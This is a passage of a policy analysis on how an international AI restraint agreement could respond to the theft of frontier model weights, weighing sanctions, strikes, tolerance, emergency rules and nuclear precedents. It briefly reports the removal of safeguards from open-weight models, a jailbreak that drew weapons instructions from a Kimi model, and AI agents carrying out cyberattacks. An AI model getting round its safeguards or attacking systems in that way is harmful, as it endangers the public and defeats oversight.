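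A restraint agreement would answer part of the first objection, because a training cap is a much clearer limit than "close to superintelligence". A theft strengthens the other objections, because the thief can work with fewer chips, which are harder to find and hit. The thief could also cut a small cluster off from outside networks, as China does with a much larger site in *AI 2027*.

The threat also comes too late to prevent the theft, which may be over before anyone notices. It can only discourage what the thief does next, and only if the thief believes it will be left alone if it holds back. The attacks on Iran make this harder to believe, because Iran was admitting inspectors almost every day when they began. If members want a thief to go no further than running the model, they would have to say so clearly and then tolerate the thief running it.

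### Whether acting together strengthens the agreement

A joint operation could bring members closer, because they would share the risk and the thief's hostility, and each would find it awkward to deal privately with the thief afterwards. It would also be some evidence that the theft was not staged, since a member that had secretly given its model away would be reluctant to help destroy the recipient's data centre.

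Two governments acting together against a stolen model would first have to agree on whom to attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials found that the international response depended heavily on establishing who was responsible. Governments that distrust each other would find it even harder to agree on who that was.

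A joint cyberattack would also show each member what the other can do. A tool that can break into the thief's data centre can probably break into a partner's. Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, most of them far from Natanz, and security companies published detailed studies of how it worked. A member that used its best tools against a thief might not be able to use them again, and its main rival would learn what to defend against.

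If Chinese operators helped break into the servers holding a stolen American model, they would be tempted to keep a copy and might be able to. The United States would therefore have good reason to keep them away from those servers, and China would have the same worry if the model were Chinese. The victim will probably want to deal with the copies alone, so its partner would have to trust its account of what happened.

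Alliances could turn an attack on the thief into a conflict between members. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. If North Korea stole an American model and the United States bombed the data centre where it ran, China would have to choose between that treaty and its promise under Article XII. The United States would face the same choice if the thief were one of its own allies. Even without an alliance, the two governments may see an attack very differently. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when the Security Council met in October 2026, China and Russia voted against putting Iran's nuclear programme on the agenda.

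*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by Burdette, Mueller and colleagues that RAND summarises, lists preventive attacks as one of the six ways. Burdette and colleagues think AI is unlikely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. But an agreement that commits its members to attacking outsiders would weaken the protection that comes from leaders trying to manage crises. Attacks can also fail to settle a dispute. The 12-day campaign against Iran in 2025 was supposed to do so, but a larger war began eight months later.

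Restricting the thief's chips carries much less of this risk. Each member can control its own exports and cloud companies without showing the other any secret tools, and each can check from trade records and inspections whether the other is doing its part. If it turns out that the wrong country was accused, members can resume sales the next day, whereas they can't undo an air strike.

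## Accepting the theft as a bounded loss

Members could also leave the stolen model alone. They would keep their own limits and make no attempt to recover or disable the copies. Instead, they would defend against the model, for example by patching vulnerable software, and work to prevent a second theft, starting with closing the thief's way in. They would also keep enforcing the agreement's ordinary rules, including any chip export controls that were in force before the theft.

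### Why members might leave the thief alone

Nobody can undo the theft, so members can only decide how much more to risk because of it. In the two-member game, suppose that misuse of the model and the cost of defending against it lower the value of restraint from 3 a year to 2.2, still well above the 1.4 at which members would leave. Keeping the agreement is then worth a total of 22 to each member, compared with 20.8 for racing for one year and then returning to the old limits, and 10 for racing permanently.

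An attack on the thief's data centres might do better. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of making restraint worth 0.5 more each year, which is an expected gain of 2.5 in total. But the attack might also end the agreement, by dividing its members or drawing them into a war. On these invented numbers, the attack is worth trying only if the chance of that is below about 17 percent, because members with a working agreement have a lot to lose by escalating.

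The members also still benefit from restraining each other. If the United States and China are the main members, each remains the rival most able to overtake the other, even if a third state has one stolen model. As long as both stay under the cap and admit inspectors, each avoids the race it had most reason to fear.

### When the loss is bounded

This assumes that the stolen model can't cause a catastrophe just by running. If it can, members must control inference as well as training, as Scher and colleagues warn. They say the same of a model that can substantially automate AI development, because it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips. Members can control inference in their own data centres but not in the thief's. If the stolen model is in either category, members would have to return to containment, despite its difficulties.

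Scher and colleagues also doubt that defence alone would be enough. They suggest that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker so strongly that nobody can defend against them at a reasonable cost. Defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack those systems before that work is finished.

It is hard to be confident that today's best models are safe enough to lose. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help. But a thief can remove the safeguards, so members that accept the loss are betting that the stolen model won't provide such help.

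The thief must also lack the chips to build something much better. With 1,600 H100s, it would need about four years of algorithmic progress to train a model well beyond Grok 4, but with 16,000 it would need only about two. A loss that members could tolerate at first may therefore become intolerable if the thief keeps buying chips. A shortage of chips also does little to prevent small-scale crime. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes criminals who use models on other people's unprotected servers to plan break-ins, leaving the owners to pay for the computing.

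Finally, theft has to stay rare. In the earlier example, each theft took 0.5 off the yearly value of restraint, and members left after the third.

### What happens when near-frontier weights are public

Open-weight models give some idea of what to expect after a theft, because their developers can't control or recall them either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is close to the frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though the company concedes that the model still trails the best American models overall.

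Safeguards on such models don't last. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version altered to stop it refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models labelled "abliterated", the usual term for this. Mindgard's researchers spent a week on an earlier Kimi model and got it to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents without altering the weights. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and the instructions may not have worked, but the safeguards clearly failed.

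Misuse of stolen weights is also harder to detect. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. If those people had been running a stolen copy on their own chips, Anthropic would probably never have known.

Public weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used them to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

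No publicly known catastrophe has followed from an open release, which is mildly reassuring. But models as strong as Kimi K3 have been public for only a few months, and serious misuse could take longer to prepare or discover. A theft could also be worse than an open release, because a thief would prefer the strongest model, possibly one its owner had judged too dangerous to release.

### Defending against a model that the owner still has

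The owner of a stolen model still has the original, so it can test what the thief can now do, whereas most victims of espionage have to guess. The owner can have the model attack software used in its own country and see which attacks succeed. This requires no new training, so it wouldn't exceed the training cap.

Restricting access to the stolen model even further would be a mistake, though it may be the owner's first instinct. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which attackers and defenders each take a random time to obtain a powerful AI model that its developer is withholding. Withholding delays only people who can't get an equivalent another way. After a theft, the thief faces no delay, while the hospitals, small utilities and volunteer programmers who need the model to defend themselves may wait years.

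Publishing the weights would help those defenders but also petty criminals, who otherwise have little chance of getting such a model. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to unrestricted release, and finds that each can be best under some assumptions. After a theft, it seems most sensible for the owner to give selected defenders early access on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse.

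Early access can't put defenders ahead of the thief, but it may put them ahead of whoever gets the model from the thief. Under Commey's assumptions, and with no public release planned, the chance that defenders finish first is

μ / (μ + λ)

where μ is the rate at which defenders put their protections in place and λ is the rate at which the next attacker obtains a copy. If defenders need three months on average and the next attacker needs a year, defenders finish first 80 percent of the time. If defenders also need a year, they do so only half the time. This is theory, and nobody has measured either rate for a stolen model.

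Recent experience suggests that fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing the model generally. At the time of the announcement, over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. A thief with the same model could have found many of them too.

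AI can also write software patches. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43. But people still have to test and install each patch, and a power company may be reluctant to restart its control systems to install one. In the months after a theft, members could pay for this work, starting with the systems that the stolen model breaks into most easily, and warn the operators of those systems directly. The warnings would be much less useful if the victim were still hiding the theft.

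Biological defences can work without anyone knowing which model an attacker has. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus will usually need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can screen orders and customers. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could disguise the genes for dangerous proteins well enough to get many past the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it, so members should require it by law and press other countries to do the same.

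Preventing a second theft should be easier under a freeze than in a race. According to The Indian Express, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. A company that isn't allowed to build a better model has less reason to hurry. It can keep fewer copies of its best weights, give fewer people access, and work towards SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. The victim should also tell the other members, whose models are now obvious targets, how the thief got in.

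### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

The closest precedent for tolerating a theft is Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, if concentrated further, a bomb. The designs came from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that had some of the best in the world.

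Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that Khan joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor, in May 1972. Within a week he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo without official clearance but with his employers' consent. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Later that year his employers had him translate details of the advanced German centrifuges, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. Dutch officials became suspicious and had him moved to other work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

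The Dutch had made this easy. *Part 1* (2021), an account based on a British government file, finds that a misunderstanding about Khan's clearance led to his working on secret material he should never have had access to. He and his wife translated documents at home, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. The file gives no reason to think he was spying before 1975, but Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he was hired. Either way, governments didn't grasp how serious the loss was until 1979.

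Pakistan enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands. It had enough uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s and tested its weapons in 1998. The United States twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

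Khan then became a supplier himself. According to Laufer, he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services apparently missed the change. His three known customers were:

- **Iran**, which received centrifuge drawings and parts from the late 1980s. Khan reportedly shipped it more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995.
- **North Korea**, which is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). The dates and terms remain uncertain.
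- **Libya**, which bought 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, later ordered parts for 10,000 more, and also received a bomb design.

In October 2003 American and Italian authorities had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The following month another container of parts from the same ship reached Libya, which reported it to the Americans.

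### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had been in force for two years when Khan started work at FDO. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan never joined, so it broke no such promise.

No member left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Pakistan had acquired the bomb. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, although governments had suspected for years that Pakistan could build one. Brazil joined in September 1998, four months after Pakistan's tests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but it did so to pursue its own weapons. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

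Members responded to outsiders' weapons by tightening export controls. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. After the test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. These rules largely missed what Khan was buying, such as steel tubes and the inverters that control a centrifuge's motor, because such parts also have ordinary industrial uses. The group didn't begin controlling many of these dual-use goods until 1992.

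In 2003 the United States and ten other countries began cooperating to intercept illegal shipments, and the interception of the *BBC China* is the best-known success of that period. The UN Security Council then required every state to adopt its own controls. FFI (2007), a report from Norway's defence research institute, describes this requirement as a remedy for the gaps that Khan's network had exploited. The members' defences did improve, but some of the most important improvements came nearly thirty years after the theft.

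In the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the physicist and former weapons inspector David Albright judges the record much more harshly, calling the Khan cases a massive failure of export controls despite the success in Libya. All three of Khan's known customers belonged to the NPT when they began buying from him. An outsider's theft therefore helped some members cheat while they were still in the treaty, though it didn't drive members out.

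How much it helped is less clear. RUSI notes that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates because the country lacked the expertise to use it. Khan's goods were often second-hand, and some were so poor that he had to send replacements. Iran and North Korea also bought parts on their own, so they might have succeeded without him, though perhaps later. But Iran started from Khan's drawings and samples and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models.

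Today the treaty is under strain, and Iran is one of the main reasons. The United Nations reports that in May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without an agreed statement, largely because of disagreement over Iran. Kimball (2026) concludes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that members' support for the treaty is still strong in words but weak in practice. Iranian members of parliament have registered ten proposals to withdraw from it, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, although Iran's official policy against building nuclear weapons hasn't changed. One politician calling for withdrawal cited the effects of war and sanctions. Both the spread of Khan's designs and the attempts to stop Iran by force have therefore contributed to the strain.

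The Khan case is good evidence that a restraint agreement can survive theft by an outsider, but also that the theft can cause harm for decades.

### Where stolen weights are different

Even with Khan's blueprints, Pakistan still had to build machines whose rotors turn more than 100,000 times a minute, which The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes as at the limits of modern engineering. It then needed years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Someone who steals weights gets a finished product and may have it running within days if the chips are ready.

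Governments could also intercept Khan's goods. Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges needed about a million parts, many of which had to travel from a factory in Malaysia through Dubai. A thief who sells a model can send the buyer a file. Members could intercept shipments of chips to the buyer, but a buyer that already has 16 H100s may not need more. Each sale also leaves the thief's own copy intact, so one theft can supply any number of customers.

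Model weights also have more potential thieves than centrifuge designs did. Few countries could have turned those designs into a bomb, but a criminal group that could never train a frontier model might still steal and run one.

Perhaps the most important difference is that under an AI freeze, a thief draws level with the strongest members and could in time pass them. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and a small Pakistani arsenal was never going to overtake them. The NPT's survival is therefore reassuring if the thief can only run the model, but it is little evidence about what would happen if the thief can improve it.

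### Whether tolerance invites more theft

If the first thief keeps the model and suffers no harm, other outsiders may try the same thing. Suppose at most one theft happens each year and, as in the earlier example, the third ends the agreement. At a 5 percent annual risk of theft, the chance of three or more thefts within twenty years is about 7.5 percent. If tolerating the first theft doubled the annual risk to 10 percent, the chance would be 32 percent.

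Better security has the opposite effect. If members responded to the first theft by cutting the risk to 2 percent a year, they would have enough confidence in the future to stay in the agreement even after a third theft. The chance of three more thefts in the next twenty years, bringing the total to four, would be about 0.7 percent. The objection is therefore strongest against members that tolerate a theft without improving their security.

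Members that accept the loss of the model can still punish the thief. They can impose sanctions while keeping the limits and leaving the stolen copies alone, and the sanctions may deter other outsiders even if the thief ignores them. A freeze also gives the first thief less reason to steal again, because there is no better model to take. Once defenders have patched the flaws that the model can find, a second outsider gains less by stealing it.

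None of this prevents the thief from selling copies. The members' security can't stop a buyer, who gets the model without breaking into anything. Each sale could reduce the value of restraint as much as another theft would. American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan for years as a buyer of nuclear technology for Pakistan and missed that he had also become a seller. Members that decide to tolerate a stolen model should therefore watch above all for signs that the thief is passing it on, and be ready to stop tolerating it if so.

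## Agreeing on the response in advance

A government whose best model has just been stolen has to respond quickly, under pressure at home and with little reliable information about the thief. It also has to guess what its partner will do. In the two-member game, if a theft reduces the yearly value of restraint to 1.5, a member should race once it thinks its partner is more likely than not to race. A rule that both members wrote beforehand can reduce each member's fear that the other will race, because each knows what the other has promised to do.

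By publishing a rule, members also let the thief know the consequences of training the model further. They can announce them without revealing how they would detect the training.

### Rules that misfire

Some reports of theft will be wrong, and members following the rule will respond to those too. In the game, a false alarm that starts a suspension lowers the agreement's value as much as a real theft does. If the risk of theft is 5 percent a year and false alarms add another 5 percentage points, the agreement is worth 18.3 under a rule of suspending for one year, down from 19.1 without false alarms. If members quit at the first alarm, its value falls from 13.8 to 10.5.

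An outsider could also trigger the rule on purpose. If every theft suspended the limits for two years, a state that wanted the agreement to fail could steal weights again each time the limits resumed. It could also plant evidence blaming another country, so that the members sanctioned the wrong government.

Members can remove most of this temptation by promising to keep the cap after a theft and to suspend it only in response to what the thief then does with the model. The theft itself would start only an investigation and defensive work. If the thresholds are exact, a thief can still stay just below them. For example, if sanctions begin at 1,000 copies, a careful thief will run 900, though without the rule it might have run more.

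### How much flexibility to allow

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in trade, where a government promises low tariffs without knowing which of its industries will later demand protection. George Downs and David Rocke argue in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that fairly weak penalties can suit this situation. A government under exceptional pressure can then break its promise, accept the penalty and stay in the agreement. Severe penalties would prevent more breaches, but governments might refuse to sign, or leave when the pressure became too great.

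After a theft, a member might train a defensive model slightly above the cap. An agreement that penalized this would probably last longer than one that collapsed over it. But a model, unlike a tariff, remains after the violation ends, so members can tolerate a modest overrun in post-training but not a new training run on the scale of Grok 4.

Escape clauses let a government set aside a promise lawfully. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) finds that using such a clause has to carry a penalty. Without one, governments will use the clause whenever that is convenient. If the penalty is too heavy, nobody will use the clause, and the agreement will be as likely to break down as it would be without the clause.

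The game gives a rough idea of how large the penalty for using the clause should be. If the other member keeps restraining and the agreement then continues as usual, a member that races alone for a year gains 2 when restraint is worth 3, and 2.8 when a theft has cut that value to 2.2. A penalty between 2 and 2.8 would therefore discourage a member from using the clause in a normal year but not after the theft. By this standard the naval clause of 1930 was far too easy to use, since a party only had to say how much extra tonnage it wanted and why. An AI agreement could require the member that uses the clause to pay into a fund for defending against the stolen model.

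In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos suggests that states sign agreements for a limited time, learn from experience and renegotiate, because they often don't know beforehand how an agreement will divide the benefits. Her main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which originally ran for 25 years. Renegotiation is less useful when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because members then learn little from the results.

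Members learn a lot about their security from a theft. Suppose they think the annual risk of theft is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent. A theft in the first year should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 50 percent to 83 percent, which is enough to justify reviewing security at once. But they learn almost nothing about whether the thief can improve the model, which may take a year or more to become clear. They would do better to leave a general review of the cap until then, unless the thief is visibly moving faster.

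Finke sees two drawbacks to fixed terms. Developers that expect the limits to expire can spend the last years preparing to race, and lobbyists gain a date to organise around. Members could reduce both problems by setting an expiry date only for the rules on theft, which they might renegotiate every five years while the cap continued.

### Who has to agree

A response can start automatically, start unless a majority objects, or wait for everyone's consent. To compare these rules, suppose each member judges a report of theft correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and supports acting only if it believes the report. The table gives the chance that the members act.

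| Rule | Two members, real theft | Two members, false report | Fifteen members, real theft | Fifteen members, false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unless a majority objects | 96% | 36% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Unanimous consent | 64% | 4% | 3.5% | Almost none |

With two members, a majority means both of them. A larger council filters out false reports much better under the objection rule, but almost never acts if every member must agree. In practice governments don't judge independently, since allies tend to vote together and a member that trades with the thief may object to sanctions even if it believes the report.

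The best rule depends on how much harm the members would do by acting on a false report. Suppose that one report in ten is false, and that taking a given step after a real theft has a benefit of 1. With two members, automatic action is best if the harm is less than about 0.6 on the same scale, and unanimous consent is best if it is more than 9. In between, they should act unless both object.

A 30-day halt to chip sales does little lasting harm to a country that turns out to be innocent, so it could be automatic. Broad sanctions probably belong under the objection rule. Air strikes and suspensions should both need unanimous consent, because nobody can undo a strike or the training done during a suspension. For strikes, this would be stricter than Article XII of the MIRI draft, which lets a member attack and face a review afterwards.

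A suspension of the limits should end automatically on a fixed date unless every member agrees to extend it. If restoring the limits required unanimous consent, one member could keep them off for ever.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council used this kind of reversal in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but it could not block their return under the resolution's "snapback" procedure. A party to the deal could report "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote on continuing the sanctions relief. If that vote failed, even because of a single veto, the old sanctions would return automatically (UN News, 2025).

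Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025:

- **28 August:** They notified the Council. Britain later said it had offered Iran an extension of the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.
- **19 September:** A resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.
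- **26 September:** Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to leave time for talks. It failed by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records.
- **27 September:** Six earlier resolutions came back into force at 8 p.m. New York time, according to a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office.

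The procedure ran as written, but governments still disagree about whether anyone validly started it. Britain argued that a notification from one party was enough to start it. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the objection that the three countries had skipped the deal's 35-day dispute process. Russia told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In March 2026, Russia added that the three had lost the right to use the procedure by violating the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

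Enforcement has suffered as a result. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions had not met in the year since the Council re-established it. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts meant to monitor violations. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

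The automatic rule also gave Iran a specific response that it could threaten to retaliate against. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reported in September 2025 that Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned. Iran has not left the treaty so far.

Even when an AI agreement makes a response automatic, an unwilling government can refuse to carry it out. Members should therefore make automatic only the steps that each can take alone, such as stopping its own chip exports. They should appoint the investigators and agree on their budget before any theft, so that no member can block the response by refusing to fill a post. The response should begin when the technical body makes a finding of fact, such as that the outsider's model matches the stolen one. A member could still dispute the finding, but it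 would be harder to object that the wrong government had raised the alarm.

### The MIRI draft's emergency power

The MIRI draft contains a faster procedure that members could adapt. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. MIRI describes such a change as lasting 30 days "unless the Council objects". The text by Scher and colleagues is stricter, because the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. Each could presumably veto it sooner, since council members can overrule the technical body.

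Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, makes an emergency change easier to keep. A council of 15 states first seeks consensus. If it can't reach one within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. This prevents one government from blocking a response, but the United States or China could be outvoted on how much computing it may use, and neither seems likely to accept that.

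After a theft, the Director-General might use this power to make it harder to run the stolen model secretly on members' territory. If the monitoring limit fell from 16 H100s to six, an unmonitored cluster would have at most 480 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for a trillion-parameter model even at 4 bits per parameter. But many more owners would have to declare their chips. The 15-member version gives states 120 days to find and register their clusters when the treaty begins, so a 30-day change might lapse before most of the newly covered owners had complied.

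The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General may loosen limits as well as tighten them. A member that wanted to resume development could claim that keeping the cap after a theft was itself a security risk. In 30 days, 200,000 H100s could do nearly 60 percent of the computation of the Grok 4 training run. The safest remedy would be to allow the emergency power to be used only to tighten limits.

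### What the victim owes the other members

Members will be reluctant to sanction a thief if the victim didn't take reasonable care to protect its weights. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, is a useful model for requiring such care. It requires states to maintain a system for protecting nuclear material in use, storage and transport, but a theft doesn't by itself put a state in breach.

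An AI agreement could require protections such as encrypted storage and approval by several people before anyone opens a complete set of weights. Members might demand SL3 on RAND's security scale from the start and SL4 within three years. Requiring SL5 immediately would probably put honest members in breach.

The MIRI draft's inspection rules don't quite cover what should happen after a theft. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a "challenge", but the Executive Council has to approve the challenge unanimously and needs credible information about dangerous AI activities. Having weights stolen is not such an activity, so members would need a separate rule under which reporting a theft automatically gives the technical body's inspectors access.

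A victim found negligent could lose privileges. For example, it might have to keep its complete weights at one approved site, and inspectors might refuse new training runs until it had fixed the problem. Unlike a fine, these penalties directly make a second theft less likely. Any money the victim owes should go towards defending against the stolen model, because paying it to the other members would reward them for exaggerating the victim's carelessness.

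Any penalty for negligence gives victims another reason to keep quiet. In 2016 hackers stole Uber's data on 57 million users and drivers while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the theft for a year. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing the investigation.

In the game, when a one-year suspension was the only penalty, hiding a theft was worthwhile if the chance of discovery was below 10 percent. If the victim also loses 2 for negligence, whether it reports the theft or somebody else discovers it, that threshold rises to 19 percent. If prompt reporting halves the negligence penalty and concealment doubles it, the threshold falls to 13 percent. Adjusting the penalty this way can therefore remove much, but not all, of the added incentive to hide a theft.

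American aviation regulators have offered a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI agreement could offer the same leniency to a member whose carelessness allowed the theft, but not to one that arranged it.

### Three thefts worked through

The tables below apply these rules to three cases, assuming the United States and China are both members. The cases, time limits and thresholds are the author's judgements, and no published plan proposes them. The time limits run from when the victim finds strong evidence that somebody has copied the weights.

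| Response | Criminals publish the weights | A state with 1,600 H100s steals them | A state with 200,000 H100s steals them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a bounded loss | Yes, with urgent help for defenders | Yes, if the thief gains few chips and sells no copies | Only while the thief is not training a successor |
| Sanctions | Prosecute the thieves and freeze their money | Start with companies that supply its chips and computing | Sanction suppliers, then the state's wider trade |
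| Contain or disable | Remove copies from major sites and check large cloud customers | Stop chip sales and rentals, without attacking | Stop chip sales and rentals, and attack only as a last resort |
| Resume together | No | No, unless the thief passes the members | Prepare a suspension, but don't start it yet |

| Stage | Criminals publish the weights | A state with 1,600 H100s steals them | A state with 200,000 H100s steals them |
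|---|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | The victim reports the theft, and selected defenders get supervised access to the model | The victim reports the theft, inspectors secure its logs, and members halt chip sales to the suspect | As for the smaller state, and members begin talks with the suspect and with each other about a suspension |
| First 90 days | Patch the most exposed systems and extend DNA screening | Confirm who has the weights, sanction suppliers and offer membership | Decide by day 30 whether a successor is in training, and by day 45 whether to suspend the limits |
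| Evidence for a harsher step | A state gathers chips to improve the model | The thief passes 5,000 H100s or sells a copy | Intelligence and electricity use both point to a large training run |
| Evidence for a suspension | An outsider's improved model beats the members' best | The same, confirmed by independent tests | The run will probably produce a better model, and members can't stop it |

If the thieves publish the weights, the model spreads most widely, but no single outsider gains an exclusive advantage. Publication may cause more trouble between members, because Chinese companies, for example, could download a stolen American model without breaking any promise. Members should agree in advance that they may run such a model in monitored data centres but may not train it beyond the usual ceiling. Without that rule, a dispute over what each member may do with the model could damage the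 agreement more than the theft.

The state with few chips could train the stolen model past the draft's post-training ceiling in less than a day, probably before anyone noticed, so crossing that ceiling would be a poor trigger for a response. Chip purchases give more warning. With 5,000 H100s, the thief would need roughly three years of algorithmic progress to train a model well beyond Grok 4, about a year less than it would need with 1,600. If members suspected that it had found better algorithms, that would justify more intelligence work, but not a suspension.

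Members would have much less time to respond to the state with many chips. Its 200,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run almost twice in 90 days, and could complete a run ten times as large in about 17 months, even without better algorithms. Three months of consultation, as the naval powers had in the 1930s, would therefore be too slow. If members agreed to a suspension, they could start by raising only the post-training ceiling, for six months.

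Members should also agree beforehand what a refusal to answer means. The naval powers correctly took Japan's silence in 1938 as an admission, but an innocent state might refuse to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. If a suspect with a large chip stock refuses inspection for 30 days, members could treat this as grounds for sanctions, but a suspension should require evidence of the training run itself, from at least two sources that don't depend on the victim.
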